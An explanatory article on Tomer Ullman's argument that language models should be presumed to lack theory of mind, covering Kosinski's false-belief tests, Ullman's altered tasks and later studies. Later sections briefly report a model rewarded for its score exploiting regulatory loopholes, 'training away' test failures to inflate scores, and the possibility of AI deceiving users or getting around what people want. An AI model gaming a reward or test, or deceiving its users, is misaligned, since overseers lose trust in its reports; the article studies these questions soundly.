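# Tomer Ullman on testing language models for minds and cognitive abilities

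## Ullman's work and the 2023 dispute over theory of mind

Tomer Ullman is a cognitive scientist at Harvard University who studies how children and adults reason about objects and other people. He has also written about what evidence would show that a large language model has a mental ability, such as understanding what someone else believes. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model that ChatGPT runs on, is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Ullman argues that researchers should assume a model lacks a mental ability until strong evidence shows otherwise. He presented this view in a short paper in February 2023, replying to a claim by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski.

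Ullman studied cognitive science and physics at the Hebrew University and received his doctorate from MIT in 2015, according to the biography accompanying Data Skeptic's podcast episode with him, *AI Fails on Theory of Mind Tasks*. Harvard University's profile, *Tomer Ullman*, lists him as Morris Kahn Associate Professor of Psychology. He builds computational models of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. In an interview with Annie Brookman-Byrne, *The cognitive psychologist tracing the roots of intuitive thinking*, he illustrated both with a mug thrown across a room. An onlooker with no training in physics will have some idea of where the mug will land and whether it will shatter, and will probably also wonder whether the thrower is angry.

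Ullman's interest in machines predates the chatbots. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (published in a journal in 2017), Lake, Ullman and two colleagues (2016) distinguished two approaches to intelligence. One treats learning as finding patterns that allow good predictions, and the other treats it as building models of the world that can explain what happened and what might have happened instead. They placed human thought in the second category and described intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as "start-up software" present early in childhood, whether innate or learned. They thought the neural networks of the time lacked much of this software, but expected that later networks might well have it, including theory of mind.

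### Theory of mind and the false-belief tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Some authors use the term for the behaviour and others for the mental process behind it, which explains much of the disagreement about machines. The standard test is a false-belief task, which asks what a person with a false belief will think or do. The belief has to be false because, if Sally were right about where her marble was, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without considering what she believed.

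The dispute involved two false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-contents task, or Smarties task, a child sees a crayon box and learns that it holds sweets. The experimenter then asks what another person, who has not looked inside, will think is in the box. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, best known as the Sally–Anne test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

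### Kosinski's claim

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave tasks of both types to nine language models. The classic versions might have been in the models' training text, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, 20 of each type. The models continued unfinished sentences instead of answering questions, and Kosinski recorded the probability each model gave to each possible next word.

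In one story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". When Sam instead opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might hint at a mistake, so he added an indirect prompt in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating" something. With this prompt, the probability of "chocolate" was 82%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. When the model had to complete a sentence about where John thinks the cat is, it gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

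Each story also had a reversed version, with the popcorn and the chocolate (or the box and the basket) swapped, and a model had to get all six prompts right to solve a task. Random guessing between two words would succeed about once in 64 tries. GPT-3.5 solved 37 of the 40 tasks, or 93%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of nine-year-olds. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 had solved 70%, and the small models almost none. To check whether word counts alone could explain the answers, Kosinski shuffled the words of the popcorn and cat stories 10,000 times each. GPT-3.5 then produced the right pattern of answers for only 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories.

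Kosinski concluded that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. The alternative, in his view, was that the models exploit unknown regularities in language, which would cast doubt on the tests as measures of people too. By late March he had added GPT-4, and the publicly reported scores, for instance in Oliver Whang's New York Times article *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* (2023), were 90% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4. Ullman told Discover magazine that spring, "If it were true, it would be a watershed moment."

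The

 peer-reviewed version, Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), reports lower scores. GPT-4 solves 75% of the tasks, level with six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. The test had become harder. Reviewers had asked for changes to the stories, and Kosinski had added true-belief controls, which are near-copies of a story in which the character is not mistaken. In one, John stays in the room and sees Mark move the cat. In another, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the same basket. A model that had learned only the rule "the character is always wrong" would fail these controls. Each task now had one false-belief story, three controls and the reversals of all four, with two prompts for each story, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

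In a preprint of the same study, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% with the rewritten stories and then to 20% with the controls, while GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75% under both changes together. Kosinski took the contrast as a sign that GPT-4's success was robust. But the drop from 60% to 20% is weaker evidence against GPT-3.5 than it looks, because stricter scoring lowers any imperfect score. A model with a 60% chance of passing each pair of a story and its reversal, independently of the other pairs, would pass all four pairs only 13% of the time.

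### Ullman's altered tasks

Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, posted on 16 February, twelve days after Kosinski's first version. He made four altered tasks from the popcorn story and four from the cat story. Each had a small change that altered the right answer but left the task solvable by the same kind of reasoning. He otherwise followed Kosinski's procedure, giving GPT-3.5 the same unfinished sentences, adjusted slightly where a change required it, and reading its probabilities in the same way. He chose GPT-3.5 because it had scored best, and he expected weaker models to fail wherever it failed.

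| Change to the story | Wrong word | Probability after "believes" or "thinks" | Probability after "loves eating" or "will look for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her the bag holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
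| The cat's containers are see-through | chest (in place of the basket) | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The prompt asks about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

When the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what she believes is inside. When Sam cannot read the label, the 98% it gave to "chocolate" counts against the model because the word means nothing to her. "Popcorn" would not be a well-founded answer either, since she cannot see into the bag.

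GPT-3.5's answer about Mark's belief is perhaps the most awkward result for Kosinski's interpretation. Answering correctly requires no knowledge of glass or plastic, and the question is no harder than the one about John. Mark put the cat in the box, yet GPT-3.5 gave 99% to "basket" as where he thinks it is. Ullman suspected that many Sally–Anne stories in the training text might have left the model with a fixed pattern in which people look for an object where it isn't. The prompt about where Mark will look produced a much more even split, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

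Some of the eight stories test theory of mind less clearly than others. In the one with the phone call, John hears that Mark is going to move the cat and believes it, but Ullman kept Kosinski's closing sentence, which says that John does not know what happened in the room while he was away. A careful reader could take that sentence to override what John heard. Kosinski's later controls include a similar story without the sentence, in which Mark phones after the move to say that the cat is now in the box. GPT-4 gave "box" 100%. Ullman acknowledged that the story with the cat on the containers might expose a weakness in understanding scenes or spatial relations rather than a lack of theory of mind. In his further checks of the story with see-through containers, the errors persisted when John looked carefully around the room.

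Ullman also had to correct an early version of the paper, which reported that GPT-3.5 got both prompts wrong when the bag was transparent. The model got the "loves eating" prompt right, with 58% for "popcorn" and 36% for "chocolate". Ullman traced the error to a double space before the words "Sam finds the bag", which raised "chocolate" to 53% and made it the model's answer. The error supports his view that the model's answers were fragile, since an extra space would not change a reader's idea of what Sam believes. It also shows that a single prompt is weak evidence, whether the model passes or fails.

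Kosinski made a related complaint in his revised preprint, that eight altered stories drawn from two of his 40 tasks cannot show how often a model fails. Later work has answered this complaint for the transparent container change. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that change on 14 stories, sampling each model 20 times per story. GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 20%, so the weakness was not limited to the popcorn story or the older model. GPT-4's accuracy rose to about 90% when the story added that the character looks at the container and recognises what is inside. On this evidence, GPT-4 often failed to infer that a character who looks at something recognises it, which is a narrower fault than having no grasp of beliefs.

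All of Ullman's figures come from a model that has long been superseded. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the month of his last revision, and by the time Pi and colleagues ran their final checks, the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using was no longer available. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 comparison with 1,907 people, used a wider set of tests and found that GPT-4 models performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble recognising a faux pas. Ullman had compared testing any one model to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a basin full of holes, and had thought it reasonable to suppose that some later model would pass his altered tasks.

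For that reason he meant his general position to outlast the results on GPT-3.5. He thought researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model does not have theory of mind, and that a telling failure should count for more than a high average score. He also thought right answers alone should not settle the question, because it also matters how the model arrives at them.

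## Why Ullman presumes that a model lacks a capacity

Ullman's presumption matters most when researchers can read the evidence either way, and he thinks they usually can. In July 2023 he described two broad camps. One credits language models with glimmers of reasoning or understanding, and the other, which includes him, is much more cautious. He thought all sides had good, smart people who disagreed because there was no conclusive evidence, since nobody has a "Geiger counter" that beeps near intelligence. Whang reported on a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether LLMs could eventually "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense", with 51% believing they could and 49% believing they could not.

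Ullman thinks researchers should begin "by presuming strongly" that a model lacks a given ability, because people see minds too readily and because the way developers build and train LLMs makes human-like abilities unlikely to arise without further help. In his 2023 paper, he called this starting point the "zero-hypothesis", which is the default position until evidence overturns it.

### The tendency to see minds

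Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states or abilities to something that may not have them. Ullman compares the risk with seeing faces in clouds, or ascribing mental states to the wind or to germs. He considers the habit part of intuitive psychology, because people use the same expectations to make sense of one another and of anything that seems to act with a purpose. He told Discover that "we tend to attribute theory of mind" to things that look like agents.

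His example in Whang's article is a 1944 study by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle and asked them to write down what happened. Nearly all of them described the shapes as people, even though the shapes did not speak. One participant called a triangle "the villain" and said it was spying on young love. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, did little more than repeat a patient's words with a few prompts added, but many people believed it understood them. More recently, the Oxford Uehiro blog described a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. It also described a separate survey in which reading real ChatGPT transcripts made people more inclined to see it as human-like.

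Consciousness differs from theory of mind, so the 67% shows a general readiness to see minds but little about this ability in particular. Ullman's conclusion also doesn't follow from the bias, which makes observers' impressions weaker evidence but doesn't make a given model any less likely to keep track of what people believe. Kosinski did not rely on impressions when he measured the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to words. The bias could affect only the next step, when someone decides that a high probability for "chocolate" shows an understanding of Sam's belief. The bias is a good reason to demand better tests, but to justify a low starting probability that a model has the ability, Ullman needs to rely on what he knows about the models.

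A model's description of itself is no better as evidence. In the Santa Fe Institute's 2024 podcast episode *What kind of intelligence is an LLM?*, Ullman recalled asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how it would write its name in Hebrew. Claude replied in Hebrew that its Hebrew was too weak to write "Claude", but the reply included the name written in Hebrew.

### What a model learns from predicting text

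Ullman told Will Douglas Heaven that he had been "very skeptical given what I know about how large language models are built" (Heaven 2023, *Large language models aren't people*). In the main stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network so that it predicts the next word of a text more accurately. The finished model then writes by predicting one word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent what anybody believes. The model will learn to do so only if it helps with prediction, and Ullman expects it to find simpler ways to predict.

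On the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Ullman said that people have something like an "inverse planning model". They know roughly how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and can reason backwards from what someone does to what that person must believe or want. He suspected that LLMs were instead acquiring "a better and better library or table", and thought they handled intuitive physics in much the same way, though he added, "I could be wrong."

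Melanie Mitchell, one of the hosts, asked whether LLMs learn as children do. Ullman said no, and used mountains to describe two other views, both of which he rejects. Some people in AI accept that a model takes a different route from a child but think it reaches the same summit. Others think there are many equivalent summits, so a model could end up with an alien intelligence as good as a child's. Rejecting the second view is bolder, because a mind could work quite differently from ours and still keep track of beliefs.

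Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, the episode's other guest, gave the best argument against Ullman's view of training. Suppose a text records two chess masters calling out their moves, and the next word is Garry Kasparov's reply. To predict that reply well, a model would have to simulate a chess master. The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Novels, court reports and gossip are full of people acting on mistaken beliefs, and a model that could work out what those people believed would better predict the next sentence. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue more generally that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language will learn a compressed model of the world, including much of the conceptual and causal structure behind human thought.

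This shows only that prediction could produce theory of mind. Ullman's altered tasks suggested that it had not done so in GPT-3.5. Joshua Tenenbaum, who wrote the 2017 paper on human-like machines with Lake and Ullman, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that there is far more to intelligence than language. He would combine language with explicit probabilistic models of how people think. In 2023, Ullman similarly proposed joining language models to existing computational models of theory of mind instead of waiting for the ability to emerge from more text.

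Ullman's claim is about what arises from next-word prediction alone, so it weakens as developers add other kinds of training. Companies already train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its outputs come closer to a stated goal. If reaching the goal depended on predicting how people would react, the training might favour some way of tracking their beliefs. That would depend on the goal and on what shortcuts the model could find, and knowing how next-word prediction works in general is not enough to tell.

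### How much the starting point matters

If few models have a capacity, most of those that pass a test for it may still lack it. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not Ullman's, that 50 of 1,000 models, or 5%, have some capacity. Models with the capacity pass the test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 80% of the time, perhaps because the training text contains many similar questions. Then 45 of the 50 models with the capacity pass, but so do 760 of the 950 without it. The chance that a passing model has the capacity is therefore 45 in 805, or 5.6%, barely above the initial 5%. If models without the capacity pass only 10% of the time, 95 of them pass, and the chance rises to 45 in 140, or 32%.

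Someone who began at 50% would reach 53% after the easy test and 90% after the hard one. The same result on the hard test leaves one researcher nearly convinced and the other still doubtful, though both have calculated correctly. More good evidence would bring their estimates closer. A second independent pass on an equally hard test would raise the sceptic's estimate from 32% to 81%. With only the easy test, the sceptic would need 25 independent passes to reach even odds, and passes on 25 versions of the Sally–Anne story would hardly be independent.

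Ullman has not put a number on his presumption, and his term "zero-hypothesis" leaves it unclear whether he means a null hypothesis or a low starting probability that the model has the capacity. In ordinary statistics, a researcher keeps the null hypothesis until a result is surprising enough to reject it, so several weak results may not be enough. A low starting probability rises a little with every informative pass. "Presuming strongly" sounds like a low probability. But on the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Ullman said that even if a model passed the altered tests, he would still be "very suspicious and skeptical" that it had learned anything like an inverse planning model. If every pass can be put down to a larger table, no number of passes would count as evidence. Ullman avoids this problem by allowing for another kind of evidence, as he would welcome a way to read the model's algorithm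 directly.

One common complaint is that this holds machines to an unfair standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that some current systems perform comparably to human experts, while we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". That is true, but someone reasoning well would need less evidence from a person than from a machine, because we already know a great deal about strangers before they say anything, including that they have brains like ours and were once children. The complaint has more force against someone whom no amount of evidence from a machine would persuade.

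### Hallucinations and loopholes

Ullman also worries about anthropomorphism in the words people use for a model's mistakes. Developers and journalists often say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states something false. "Hallucinations is probably giving them too much credit," Ullman said on the Santa Fe Institute podcast, and he called the term "a brilliant bit of marketing" for machines that were simply getting things wrong.

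He then distinguished proposing hypotheses from pretending and hallucinating. Someone guessing what is in a closed box is proposing hypotheses. They might suggest a mouse, but probably not an elephant, and certainly not the idea of sadness. Someone who says there is a tiny dragon in their hand may be pretending, and is hallucinating only if they believe it. Ullman thought LLMs did something close to proposing hypotheses, and did not pretend or hallucinate. This fits the hosts' own experiment, in which they asked ChatGPT for episodes of their podcast and it listed four plausible titles, none of which existed.

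Shanahan preferred to describe LLMs as playing roles, like an improvising actor who is asked what books a scientist has written, names one real title and makes up another. He and Ullman agree that the model has no false belief about the books. They differ over whether LLMs pretend. Ullman says they do not, but Shanahan's comparison comes close to implying that they do. An ordinary role-player also knows the difference between the part and the truth, so the comparison needs to be used carefully to avoid attributing to LLMs the mental states it was meant to exclude.

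Anyone who says that an AI system exploits a loophole assumes that it has worked out another person's intention, which requires theory of mind. A person who exploits a loophole understands what someone wants and deliberately follows a different reading of the words. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, including Ullman, warn that what AI systems do resembles this only superficially, and that describing it as the exploitation of loopholes is "an anthropomorphization".

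In June 2026, *Science* reported on an experiment by Wei Liu of King's College London and colleagues. They set a small language model to maximise its score in 72 simulated regulatory environments. In those based on real rules, it rediscovered more than 60% of the loopholes that regulators had since closed. *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes* (Simanaitis, 2026), which quotes the *Science* article at length, reports Ullman's view that models cannot yet infer the spirit of what people mean from their literal words, a skill that people acquire as children.

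The experiment gives that view little support. The researchers rewarded the model for its score, which would have encouraged it to use a loophole whether or not it could tell what the rule was for. When asked to check its own solutions, it flagged 37% of the loopholes, which suggests some, though inconsistent, grasp of the difference. The view is also hard to reconcile, as a claim about LLMs in general, with the 2024 comparison of models and people, in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding indirect requests, where the speaker means more than the literal words.

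Some critics of anthropomorphic language go further than Ullman. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organisation EPIC, object to saying that generative AI learns, thinks or decides. Ullman talks freely about what models learn. He objects to words that assume a model has a capacity when that is still an open question.

### Minds in silicon and runaway tractors

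Despite this presumption, Ullman wrote in the 2023 paper that nothing in principle stops a computer from having every mental ability that people have, and he counted theory of mind among them. He told Discover that he accepted the idea that the mind is "somewhat like a computer", and expected people to replicate it eventually "if we don't die in the climate wars". The magazine called him optimistic, but Ullman (2023) replied on Twitter that he was not sure he would "code" his closing remark that way.

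Ullman also thinks a system can be dangerous without having a mind. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast he compared an AI without goals or beliefs to a runaway tractor, which can hurt people badly without wanting anything. A separate possibility he considered was that such systems might one day have their own goals and beliefs, understand what people want, and get around it. He could not say how close that was, but in 2024 he was "less worried about that at the moment". He called himself reasonably worried overall, but admitted that this meant little because alarmists also think their worries are reasonable. He compared this to the way every driver thinks everyone else is going too fast or too slow.

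His reaction to the loophole experiment fits the view of a model as a tractor better than the view of it as a scheming agent. Winsome Marketing quotes him asking "whose fault is that?" about a case where a model optimises the function it was told to optimise and the result is not what the person meant. On this view the danger lies in the instruction and in the people who gave it. But presuming that a model lacks a capacity may suit a scientific dispute better than a safety decision. A scientist who wrongly concludes that a model lacks an ability can correct the mistake in the next paper, while a company that makes the same mistake may already have released the model. Someone could reasonably think it 95% likely that a model cannot deceive its users and still take precautions against the 5% chance that it can.

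### Animal minds and the opposite bias

Scientists have been too sceptical about minds before. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how behaviourism took hold in psychology partly as a response to credulous claims about animals. In 1913 John Watson called on psychologists to study only what they could outwardly observe and measure, which excluded the mind. The article presents B.F. Skinner's later work as an example of how experimental rigour "went hand in hand with distorted thinking" about animals. Psychologists' strict default made overestimates of animal minds rarer but underestimates more common.

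Ullman accepts the correction for animals. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which he wrote with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, says that humans likely share basic aspects of theory of mind with non-human primates, while researchers still argue about its more advanced forms. This is consistent with his presumption about LLMs. A researcher has reason to expect a chimpanzee to have abilities similar to ours before running any test, because it shares with us a long ancestry, a similar brain and a social life in which others' intentions matter, whereas an LLM shares mainly our text. Ullman's complaint is also nearly the reverse of the behaviourists'. They wanted psychologists to study behaviour instead of the mind, but he thinks behaviour is insufficient evidence and wants to know what process produced it.

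The history is more troubling for the list of differences behind a low presumption, because such lists have a poor record. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many other animals, apart from complex language, and attributes chatbots' current limits to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. If that is right, fewer differences matter than Ullman supposes, and those that do may have little to do with working out what Sally believes.

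Critics also describe the opposite of anthropomorphism, anthropocentric bias, which is the habit of treating the human way of doing something as the only real way. Dismissing LLMs as "just" predicting the next word is an example, since one could as well say that a brain is just cells passing signals. Ullman has a better argument, based on what this kind of training tends to produce, and he tried to check it with his altered tasks. But his rejection of non-human forms of these abilities does favour the human case, and it needs a separate argument. Some philosophers take the more practical view that we attribute understanding to one another because it helps us predict what people will do. By that standard, GPT-3.5 did badly in 2023, since anyone who credited it with theory of mind would have wrongly expected it to recognise that Sam could see into a transparent bag.

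### Whether the presumption should have moved by late 2026

By 2024, Ullman already found his presumption harder to defend. After describing on the Santa Fe Institute podcast how models failed when someone altered a test, he remarked that "it's getting harder and harder to say that". The evidence since then is mixed. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argued that theory of mind requires a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and that most tests don't check for one. They looked for any such model, human-like or not, and concluded that GPT-4o's social skill did not come from one. This is good support for Ullman, and it answers the charge of anthropocentric bias, because a causal model unlike a human's would have counted. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it.

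*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes a more recent test in which models playing characters state their thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. The survey also describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are hard for models. GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these stories. Such a search will find weaknesses in any imperfect system, so the score shows that they exist but is weak evidence of how often a user would encounter them.

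Other findings count against a strong presumption. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) links the trouble with transparent containers that Pi and colleagues studied to the way LLMs learn, since a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. A model that fails because it lacks knowledge about plastic may still reason correctly about beliefs. At the University of Michigan, Richard Lewis and Chandra Sripada use LLMs to study human language and reasoning because of what Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, calls their "surprising similarities with the human mind". Sripada discussed these similarities on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in August 2026 (Preposterous Universe, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, 2026). If they extend to how models process information, and not only to their output, they weaken Ullman's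 claim that training on text is unlikely to produce anything human-like.

More results alone may not bring the two sides together. Millière (2026), in a survey written with a colleague, traces the disputes to deep philosophical disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. But some of the disagreement over the presumption goes away if we distinguish a model's behaviour from the reasoning that might produce it. In early 2023 a researcher could reasonably expect a new model to fail on a simple false-belief story it had not seen before. That expectation would be unreasonable now, and a 5% starting probability that the model would succeed would be far too low. The evidence that models get their answers by reasoning about beliefs has strengthened much less, and the best direct test so far, on GPT-4o, supported Ullman's position. A sceptic in late 2026 can reasonably start below 50%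 on the claim that a model reasons this way, but has less reason than Ullman had in 2023 to start close to zero.

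## What a model's successes and failures show

GPT-3.5 solved 37 of 40 tasks in Kosinski's study but got most of Ullman's eight altered stories wrong. Ullman thought it was a mistake to average these results, which would still give a respectable score, and used multiplication to explain why. Suppose someone says that a machine has learned to multiply, while others suspect that it has only memorised a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers. The machine gets 100 problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It has scored over 99%, but it hasn't mastered 99% of multiplication. Someone who knows the method can use it on larger numbers, including ones that aren't in the table.

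### When one failure outweighs a hundred successes

The argument depends on how a true multiplier and a lookup table would each do on the same sums. Both would get the easy ones right, so a hundred right answers on those don't help tell them apart, but the answer to the hard sum does. To illustrate with numbers that are not Ullman's, suppose a researcher initially thinks the machine is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that a true multiplier would get the hard sum wrong 2% of the time, and a lookup table 98% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the machine is a true multiplier falls from 50% to 2%.

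Now suppose the sum is hard even for someone who can multiply. A person working out 213 × 261 in their head may know the method and still lose track of a digit. If a true multiplier fails 40% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the chance that the model is a true multiplier from 50% to 29% (40 in 138), which leaves the question far from settled.

A right answer is still strong evidence in this second case. The true multiplier gets the sum right 60% of the time and the table only 2%, so a right answer raises the chance of mastery to 60 in 62, or 97%. Extra difficulties make a failure hard to interpret but barely weaken the evidence from a success, as long as a lookup table has no way of passing. Ullman's rule therefore works for tests that anyone with the ability would almost never fail. Three independent failures would lower the 29% chance of mastery to 6%, but three failures on stories about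 transparent bags may all have the same cause, so repeating a test helps less than those figures suggest.

### How successes mislead

A model's success can be misleading when the person presenting it chose the example. GPT-4 was usually wrong about the transparent containers in the stories that Pi and colleagues gave it, but it answered one story correctly every time, so a demonstration using only that story would have shown no errors.

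Choosing a narrow type of question has a similar effect. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Ullman described an image-captioning system that scores 98% on a large collection of photographs but still describes children eating a frisbee as playing with it. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous reviewer made a similar complaint about the 2024 comparison of models and people. The new false-belief stories had new characters and objects, but in all of them someone put an object away and left, and someone else moved it. The reviewer tried a different plot on GPT-4. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking out their concert tickets but moves them to another pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. The reviewer admitted that psychologists who had seen "a million" Sally–Anne stories might make the same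 mistake if skimming.

Tests in the training data are a more familiar problem. Psychologists have discussed the Sally–Anne test so often that a model could give the right answer by copying it. Kosinski's newly written stories rule out word-for-word copying, but a model could still have learned the plot.

*Training away* is harder to deal with. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the term for updating a model on the items it failed, so that its score rises while its way of solving the task stays the same. They imagine a multiplication program that is only a lookup table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, it adds the problem and its answer to the table. Its score keeps improving, and if only a limited set of numbers ever comes up, it will eventually stop making mistakes, though it still cannot multiply. Writing new questions, the usual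 remedy for a contaminated test, only adds entries to the table. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because these stay fixed. With a model available only through a company's servers, outsiders cannot tell whether a better score comes from better reasoning or from training on the test.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but real learning would also raise the score. With multiplication, one can use larger numbers to tell learning from a stored table of answers. A table of every pair of six-digit numbers would need 810 billion entries, so a program that reliably multiplied such numbers would have to be doing something else. Nobody knows how to make a similar calculation for stories about beliefs, because nobody knows how many really different stories there are.

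### Why Ullman did not publish a generator

Ullman could have answered doubts about his eight stories with a program that generated hundreds of altered tasks. He described how one might work, by varying what the characters can see, what trusted people tell them, and whose beliefs the question is about, but he chose not to provide one because developers could train a model on its output. He suspected that models might be learning "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples", which covers more and more cases without any reasoning about minds. If so, a full list of their failures would help them fill the gaps without helping researchers understand what the models had learned. In a footnote, he apologised for probably "shooting future researchers in the foot" with his own paper.

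This policy protects Ullman's tests, but it also makes his claim harder to refute. He wrote that he did not mean to detail every case he had tried, so readers cannot work out how often GPT-3.5 passed an altered story. Hand-picked failures can make any imperfect model look bad, just as one well-chosen story could have made GPT-4 look good. And if a sceptic can attribute every later success to training on published failures, it is hard to say what result would count against the sceptic's view.

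Other researchers have partly made up for this. Natalie Shapira and colleagues built a larger set of stories using Ullman's changes. Pi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right on only 18.8% of the stories with transparent containers and misleading labels. An independent group could also keep a question generator private and publish only the scores, although a company that ran its model on its own servers would still see the questions.

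### How failures mislead

Ullman wrote in 2023 that his changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" (theory of mind), but he had not tried them on people. Strachan and colleagues did, for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, after a reviewer asked for harder tests. They took his four changes to the cat story, applied them to three different stories, and gave each of the resulting 15 items to about 50 people. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people also failed on half of the changes.

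In their reply in the Nature Human Behaviour file, Strachan and colleagues say that people did badly when a character's belief could change only after the character came back into the room, as when the containers are see-through or the cat is sitting on top of them. People did better when the belief was in place before the character returned, such as when Mark phones John or when the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had followed a familiar script or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency.

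People have theory of mind and still often fail the first two changes, so failing them cannot show that someone lacks it. In the multiplication example, these changes are like problems that someone who can multiply often gets wrong. The phone call and the question about Mark are fairer tests, and GPT-3.5's failures on them in 2023 remain the most informative.

Pi and colleagues looked for the exact point where the models went wrong. Their method, SCALPEL, adds one small detail to a story at a time, and each detail supplies an inference that the model might have missed. In their stories, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time.

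| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
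| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The last two rows are controls. One shows that a longer story, with more words between the label and the question, accounts for little of the improvement. The other shows that mentioning what is in her mind accounts for only part of it.

The table only partly fits the explanation in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the models had never seen a transparent bag. Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so the problem was probably not that it didn't know what "transparent" means. Saying that the woman looked did help, and saying that she recognised what she saw helped most. Inferring that she looked and recognised the contents takes knowledge about people as much as about containers, and Pi and colleagues call such inferences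 "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind".

The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because the story says that she recognises the contents. The model only has to connect her delight with the ice cream and ignore the label, without working out what she knows. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. Their best argument that the models do more than match patterns is that the added sentences made the stories no more similar to the classic tests, so the models had no obvious pattern to copy.

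### How Ullman's rule changed by 2025

In their 2025 paper, Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept much of this criticism. They say the failures may be cases of being "wrong for the wrong reasons", and blame *auxiliary demands*, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A model might fail the popcorn story because it doesn't connect transparency with what Sam can see, or because the story is more complicated. They write that researchers had "implicitly assumed" people would not fail such altered tasks. Child psychologists have dealt with the same problem for decades, and have found signs of theory of mind in younger children by making the tests less demanding.

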